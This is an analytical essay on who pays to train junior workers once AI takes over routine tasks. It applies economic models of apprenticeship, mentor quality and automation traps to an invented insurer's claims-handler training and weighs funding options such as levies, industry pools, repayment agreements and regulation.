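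New handlers will still be improving, as radiologists did for about three years after they qualified, so the insurer should compare them with other first-year handlers. Only two people qualify each year, so the insurer will need several years of results to judge the tests. If people who scored 95 per cent handle real exceptions no better than people who scored 86, the test is measuring the wrong thing, and the insurer should replace the test cases rather than raise the pass mark.

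## Who pays for the training

Before AI, juniors usually paid for their training by working for less than their work was worth. Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, gives the example of law firms, which can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The associate accepts a lower salary in return for learning the job, and the firm recovers its costs before the associate can leave.

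Novices have exchanged labor for training for centuries. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, model a novice without money who works long hours for low wages or none in exchange for training. They quote Adam Smith's observation that apprentices who couldn't give their master money gave time instead. They also cite a study of American surgical residents, who spent 98 hours a week in hospital, about 20 of them on menial tasks.

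At the invented insurer, a junior cost £60,000 a year and settled 7,500 ordinary claims in that time, at £8 each. The system now settles those claims for very little, so a trainee's work on them no longer covers the cost of employing the trainee.

Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, disputes that juniors paid their way. In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, he writes that most of their work was unproductive, because a partner checked a first-year associate's document and often redid it. He thinks firms hired juniors mainly to turn them into seniors, and that the juniors' output offset only some of the cost. If he is right, employers have long paid much of the cost of training, and AI has removed a smaller contribution than law firms' hourly rates suggest.

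### Becker's problem

An employer that pays for training risks losing the trained person to a rival. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in the 1960s, distinguishing general skills, which are useful to many employers, from skills useful to only one. A firm that pays for general skills cannot recover the money, because a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the trained person a higher wage.

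If a rival offers one of the insurer's new handlers an extra £10,000 a year, the raise costs the rival £80,000 over the eight years a handler stays on average. The insurer spent £90,000 to produce that handler, so poaching is cheaper than training.

In Becker's analysis, workers can pay for general skills themselves, for example by accepting lower wages while they learn. But novices have little money, and a bank can't repossess what someone has learned if they fail to repay a loan. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) lists other economists' explanations for why firms sometimes pay anyway, such as that rivals may not be able to see how well a person has been trained, or that workers may find it hard to change jobs. The first explanation implies that if the insurer tests its trainees thoroughly and gives them a respected certificate, rivals will know which ones to hire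 away.

### Why a senior teaches slowly

Garicano and Rayo offer a different explanation, which depends on the timing of the training. In their model, a senior has knowledge to sell, and a novice has no money and can leave at any time. Neither can make a binding promise, so the senior teaches gradually, and the novice works unpaid to learn the rest.

The senior chooses the length of the training, *T*, in years. Let *X* be the yearly value of a fully trained person's work and *r* the yearly discount rate, which is the same for both sides.

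- A novice who can already produce *y* a year could leave and earn that amount indefinitely, which is worth *y*/*r* today.
- A novice who stays earns nothing until the training ends, and then earns *X* a year. At time *t*, this is worth (*X*/*r*) × e^(−r(T−t)).
- The senior wants the novice to produce as much as possible without leaving, and so teaches until the two amounts are equal. The novice's output is then *y* = *X* × e^(−r(T−t)), which grows at the rate *r*.
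- The senior keeps all the output. Growth and discounting cancel out, so each year's output is worth *X* × e^(−rT) at the start of training, and *T* years of it are worth *X* × *T* × e^(−rT).

That total is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The novice's output at the start is then *X*/e, or about 37 per cent of a trained person's. Garicano and Rayo use separate periods instead of continuous time but reach the same result, except for a first period in which the novice learns something and cannot yet pay. They call this result the "1/e rule" in the published version, *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017).

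In Garicano and Rayo's model, training lasts ten years at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The senior could teach everything on the first day, and drags it out only to collect more unpaid work. Garicano and Rayo think this happens in real firms. Management consultancies move juniors between clients and types of project, which the firms present as a broad education but which also prevents a junior from becoming good enough at one thing to set up alone. Garicano and Rayo describe their evidence on law firms as anecdotal.

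### What AI does to the bargain

Suppose AI can do work worth *a* per year without a person. A novice who can produce less than that adds nothing, so the senior has to bring the novice up to *a* at once. If *a* is below *X*/e (e is about 2.72), the novice still starts at *X*/e, as they would have without AI. If *a* is higher, the novice starts at *a*, and their output still grows at the rate *r*, reaching *X* after ln(*X*/*a*)/*r* years. The training is shorter because the senior has less knowledge left to sell.

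The formula for the shorter training comes from a footnote in the 2013 paper about novices who can already produce something before they start. It fits Garicano and Rayo's finding in *Training in the Age of AI* that training has a fixed length when the expertise leverage ratio is above e and gets shorter below it.

The table uses an interest rate of 10 per cent and a value of £100,000 a year for a trained person's work. The last column, *X* × *T* × e^(−rT), is the value of the novice's unpaid work discounted to the start of training.

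| Ratio *X*/*a* | AI's work alone, a year | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £33,000 | 10 years | £368,000 |
| 2 | £50,000 | 6.9 years | £347,000 |
| 1.5 | £67,000 | 4.1 years | £270,000 |
| 1.1 | £91,000 | 1 year | £87,000 |

When the ratio falls from 3 to 2, training becomes three years shorter but the senior's return falls by only 6 per cent, so crossing the threshold does not by itself end the bargain. The bargain collapses when the return no longer covers the cost of taking someone on, such as recruitment and the early months of supervision. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns of collapse below the threshold, especially where these costs are high.

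AI can also raise *X*, because experts may get more done with it. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between a rising floor (what AI can do alone) and a rising ceiling (what a trained person can do with AI). If AI doubled the trained person's output to £200,000 and could do £50,000 of work on its own, the ratio between the two would be 4. Training would last ten years again, and the senior's return would be twice what it was before AI.

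#### Two definitions of the ratio

Garicano and Rayo have changed what they compare a trained person with. The earlier version of their paper, subtitled *A Theory of Apprenticeship Viability*, divides the value of a graduate working with AI by the output of AI alone. The newer version, subtitled *A Theory of Career Viability*, divides the graduate's output by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Kellogg Insight cites the newer title but explains the older ratio.

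The two ratios are the same if a novice who barely outperforms AI produces barely more than AI does. They differ if adding even a beginner greatly increases output, perhaps because customers will pay for a human signature. Suppose AI alone produces £30,000 a year, such a novice £45,000 and an expert £100,000. The older ratio of 3.3 looks safe, but the newer ratio of 2.2 does not. A firm applying the rule should therefore measure both what AI produces alone and what its beginners produce with it.

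#### Whether the insurer can rely on it

The insurer's handlers decide claims that the system can't settle, so their ratio on exceptions is presumably well above e. By this rule, the insurer's training would pay for itself, but there are two reasons to doubt that.

The sketch credits the senior with the novice's entire output. That is reasonable if there is unlimited work, so that a novice adds to what AI produces. But the insurer has a fixed number of claims, so a trainee who settles an ordinary one only does work the system would have done. An employer in that position should count only what the novice produces above *a*. With a ratio of 2, the best length of training is then five years instead of 6.9, and the return is about £107,000 instead of £347,000.

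The larger problem is that Garicano and Rayo put no limit on how fast people can pass on knowledge. In their model, a senior can immediately raise a beginner to 37 per cent of an expert's output. No one can do that for a claims handler, and radiologists were still improving three years after they qualified. If people learn slowly, somebody has to support them until they are useful, and work on ordinary cases used to cover that expense.

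This assumption can be tested. If the model is right, training should be getting shorter in occupations where AI has taken over beginners' work without making experts much more productive. If employers instead already teach as fast as people can learn, the length of training will depend on how hard the job is, and the interest rate and AI's output will matter little.

### Who the juniors learn from

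Garicano and Rayo study one senior and one novice. Ide studies an economy with many of each and finds that AI can slow growth even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

In Ide's model, people are novices first and experts later. A novice acquires the skill of the expert they work beside, and each expert takes on several novices, so the best experts' methods spread. Novices will accept lower pay to learn from the best experts. But pay can't fall below zero, and the top experts have more applicants than places even when they pay nothing. When AI does more of the routine work, those experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices go to weaker experts, who could not afford to hire them before. They learn less there.

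Suppose 100 trainees join two insurers each year. The better insurer takes 60 and trains them to get 95 per cent of exceptions right. The other takes 40 and trains them to get 85 per cent right, so the average is 91 per cent. If AI reduces the number of trainees the better insurer needs to 40, and the other takes the remaining 60, the average falls to 89 per cent. Employment figures would not reveal this drop, because all 100 trainees would still have jobs.

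In Ide's model, output rises as soon as firms adopt AI, and the damage comes later. The top experts have no reason to avoid AI, because novices cannot pay them for the extra earnings the novices would have gained from training. If AI instead cuts the time needed to supervise each piece of work, the best experts could take on more work and more novices, and growth would rise. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of novices better, but he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. The British finding that junior jobs fell mainly at high-paying firms is consistent with his account.

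Ide's key assumption is that juniors learn their skill from their mentor, and that a good mentor teaches five people as well as one. Researchers could test it by following juniors who joined middling firms because leading firms had cut their intake. If these juniors were as capable ten years later as those who got into leading firms, learning from a better mentor would not matter much. The model gives the insurer a reason to ask which handlers its trainees sit with before asking how many trainees it has.

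### Two possible outcomes from the same technology

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), people learn by doing tasks, regardless of who works beside them. Workers build skill through the tasks that firms do not give to AI, and eventually become managers. Managers use the same AI to create new kinds of work, which gives the next workers more to learn from.

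If people can learn a great deal on the job, the model has two equilibria, or states in which nobody gains by acting differently alone. In the high-learning state, firms automate little, workers' wages are low, and people learn quickly and become skilled managers who keep creating new tasks. In the low-learning state, firms automate most tasks, the remaining workers earn higher wages, and people learn little or nothing. People who enter the high-learning economy are better off over their lifetimes as a whole.

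Cheaper AI widens the gap between the two states. In the high-learning state, managers use AI to create more tasks, and people learn faster. In the low-learning state, firms use it to automate more, and learning falls towards zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Firms' profits are about the same in both states, so employers have little reason to move an economy out of the trap, and workers bear nearly all of the loss.

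Better contracts between an employer and a trainee would not solve this problem. A junior could offer to work for less, but one junior's pay cut would be too small to change how much a firm automates. Each firm also has too little effect on the industry's supply of skilled people to take that effect into account.

Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage the new tasks. The proposal might be hard to administer because the tax office would have to work out how much profit came from automation and how much from new tasks. For example, the insurer's system pays windscreen claims, which is automation, and might also help handlers to offer a new kind of cover for home batteries, which is a new task.

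The assumption most worth checking is that people learn only from the tasks they do at work. The Navy's Digital Tutor is evidence against it in one field, since recruits learned to repair networks without years at sea. If employers can replace lost tasks with simulation at a reasonable cost, automation need not reduce learning. The two-state prediction is harder to test, but it would be much less convincing if similar industries with access to the same AI all moved in the same direction.

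### If only uncovered work counts

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) contains a stricter assumption. In this model, practice on tasks that AI can do builds only a fluency that the tool already supplies, and people become seniors by practising on work that AI does not cover. The supply of new seniors is proportional to a pipeline index, which compares juniors' unaided practice on uncovered work with its level before AI:

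index = (juniors now ÷ juniors before) × share of practice done unaided × (share of work AI does not cover now ÷ share before)

Before AI, the insurer's 380,000 ordinary claims would have taken about 63,300 hours at ten minutes each, and its exceptions would have taken 20,000 hours. Exceptions therefore account for 24 per cent of that time. If the insurer kept as many juniors as before and they did half their practice unaided, the index would be 0.12, meaning the insurer would produce new handlers at about an eighth of the old rate.

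The model's remedy is to give juniors a share of the uncovered work without help and accept lower quality while they learn. The insurer does this when it lets trainees decide exceptions. Under the model's assumption, the ordinary claims that the insurer also reserves for trainees have no training value, but the X-ray experiments suggest that people learn something from normal cases. The insurer could check whether ordinary claims help by giving one group of trainees only exceptions and another a mixture for the same number of hours, then testing both on new exceptions.

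### What the insurer's training costs

Suppose each of the twelve trainees costs £60,000 a year, including salary, a desk and the time that handlers spend teaching. The total is £720,000 a year, or £36 for each of the 20,000 exceptions and £1.80 for each of the 400,000 claims. If each trainee's decisions are worth £45,000 a year, the net cost is £15,000 per trainee, as assumed earlier, or £9 per exception and 45 pence per claim.

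The insurer can afford the training. Settling the ordinary claims by hand would take about 51 staff working 1,250 hours a year each. At £60,000 per job, the system saves about £3 million a year before the cost of the system itself. The full cost of the trainees is about a quarter of that saving, and their net cost is 6 per cent of it.

The training cost also falls if the AI improves. If it settles 97.5 per cent of claims, the insurer needs six trainees for the remaining 10,000 exceptions. Training still costs £36 per exception, but only 90 pence per claim.

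Whether the insurer recovers the cost of training depends on how much of a handler's skill is useful elsewhere. Garicano and Rayo extend their 2013 model to knowledge that is worth more inside the firm than outside it. After training, the firm can pay the person less than they produce, because they would produce less anywhere else. Knowing how this insurer's AI system goes wrong is worth more inside the firm, at least until a rival buys the same system.

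If a handler's work is worth £100,000 a year and a fifth of that depends on knowledge specific to the insurer, the insurer can keep up to £20,000 a year. At that rate, it recovers the £90,000 it spent on the handler in four and a half years. If the share is only a twentieth, it keeps £5,000 a year and has recovered less than half after eight years. To break even over eight years, the share has to be about 11 per cent. Few employers will know this share, but they can roughly estimate it from how long an experienced handler from another insurer takes to become fully useful.

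### Finding the money

The models imply different uses for the money. If Garicano and Rayo are right, trainees mainly need a way to pay later for what they learn now. Ide's analysis supports funding places with the best teachers, while the analysis by Afrouzi and colleagues supports action across a whole industry. None of the schemes below does all three.

#### Trainees

Rayo told Kellogg Insight that employers could ask trainees to pay them back by working for lower pay for an extended period after training. A repayment agreement serves the same purpose by giving the trainee a debt that shrinks the longer they stay. A trainee who finishes the insurer's course has cost it £60,000 net. If the debt started at that amount and fell by £15,000 for each year the trainee stayed, one who left after a year would owe £45,000.

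Few trainees would sign that agreement, and some American states restrict contracts that charge workers for leaving. The agreement is fairer if the handler owes nothing when the insurer makes them redundant, since the insurer is better placed to bear the risk that AI will take over the job. It is also more useful if a rival that hires the handler pays the debt, because the insurer then gets its money back from the firm that benefits. The insurer would still have to cover the cost of people who drop out, which accounts for £30,000 of the £90,000 it spends on each new handler.

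In the 2013 model, a moderate grant or loan to a novice does not speed up the training, because the senior takes the money and teaches at the same pace. With the £100,000 and 10 per cent used in the table, the novice would need about £370,000 before the training got any shorter. If seniors compete for novices, even a small sum speeds up the teaching. A government that offers grants should therefore make sure trainees have several employers to choose from, or employers may take the grants without teaching any faster.

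Rayo prefers better education, so that people start work already able to do more than AI can do alone. That moves the cost of early training to students and whoever funds their universities. University might work for teaching general principles, but students can't easily learn to judge claims without seeing any.

#### Employers together

*The AI Becker problem* mentions training consortiums in which competitors share the costs. Suppose ten equal-sized insurers each pay £9 into a pool for every exception their customers generate, and the pool pays out £15,000 a year for each trainee. An insurer that trains nobody pays in £180,000 and gets nothing back, so it no longer gains by poaching. An insurer that trains more people than it needs gets paid for the extra trainees.

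An insurer can stay out of the pool and still hire the people it trains, so a voluntary pool will probably work best for things that stay when employees leave, such as practice cases. The insurer's 120 simulated claims take 1,200 hours to prepare, or 120 hours per insurer if ten share the work. They could also share the test claims. They should not agree on pay or promise not to hire each other's staff, because competition law generally forbids both.

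A levy makes every large employer contribute. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* cites the British apprenticeship levy, a payroll charge that employers can reclaim only through approved training. It proposes a similar fund, paid for by firms that use AI to automate entry-level jobs, to support training programmes across industries.

The British levy covers courses and assessment but not wages, and the insurer's costs are mostly wages and its handlers' time. Employers may also reclaim the money for training they would have provided anyway. A fund that charges firms for automating entry-level jobs would have no jobs to count at a new insurer that never employed any juniors. Charging by the exception, as the pool does, avoids that problem.

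#### Taxpayers

Brookings takes medical residencies as its model. Junior doctors treat real patients with gradually less supervision, and American taxpayers help pay for this through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, because the public benefits from competent doctors. A law firm could likewise have its juniors attend negotiations and practise courtroom arguments instead of reviewing documents, and treat their learning as the purpose of the job.

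The insurer's staged sign-off resembles medical residency, but residency's public funding may be harder to transfer. Residents also offset the cost of their training by working, typically 80 hours a week, and hospitals have work for them that AI cannot do. The public has a weaker interest in good claims handlers than in good surgeons. The op-ed itself concludes that taxpayers should not fund white-collar training.

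Singapore's government has been more generous. According to Silicon Continent, its SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training in judgement. If £30,000 of the insurer's £60,000 were salary, a 90 per cent refund would be £27,000 a year. Each trainee's net cost is £15,000, so the insurer would make £12,000 a year on each one and might take on more people than it could teach. A government could reduce that temptation by holding back half of the refund until the trainee passes an independent test.

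#### Customers

If one policyholder in ten claims each year, the insurer has four million policies, and the net cost of its training is 4.5 pence a policy. Customers would hardly notice paying that much more. But they can't see how well handlers have been trained when they buy a policy, so an insurer will find it hard to charge more for training them.

Business customers can see more and negotiate more. A company that pays a specialist firm to handle its claims could require the firm by contract to employ trainees, and pay it £9 per exception for doing so. The contract should also specify how well the firm's new handlers must do on a test. But business customers may instead resist paying for trainees. Some companies already refuse to pay their law firms for first-year associates' hours, and customers who know that AI does the routine work will ask why they are paying for a beginner.

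#### Regulation

A rule that binds every insurer would remove the cost advantage an insurer gets from not training its handlers. Airlines all pay for simulator sessions because the law requires them, so no airline can undercut the others by skipping them. An insurance regulator could likewise require firms to show each year that enough of their handlers can decide a set of hard claims without AI. Every insurer would pay for the training and eventually pass the cost on to customers through higher prices.

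A rule that only set a minimum number of trainees would not solve the problem Ide describes, because firms could comply by having trainees learn from less skilled people.

Regulators may also need to protect trainees from employers who keep them in training too long. Garicano and Rayo argue that limiting the length of apprenticeships would make firms teach faster. Fudenberg and Rayo add that an employer may respond to a cap on hours alone by teaching more slowly, and to a cap on length alone by demanding longer hours. They conclude that a good rule needs both. Where AI has already made training barely worthwhile, these limits could lead employers to stop taking trainees, because they would gain less from them.

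Until a regulator acts, the insurer can afford a small intake without outside funding. Two new trainees a year would cost about £90,000 net once the course was full, or less than 23 pence a claim.
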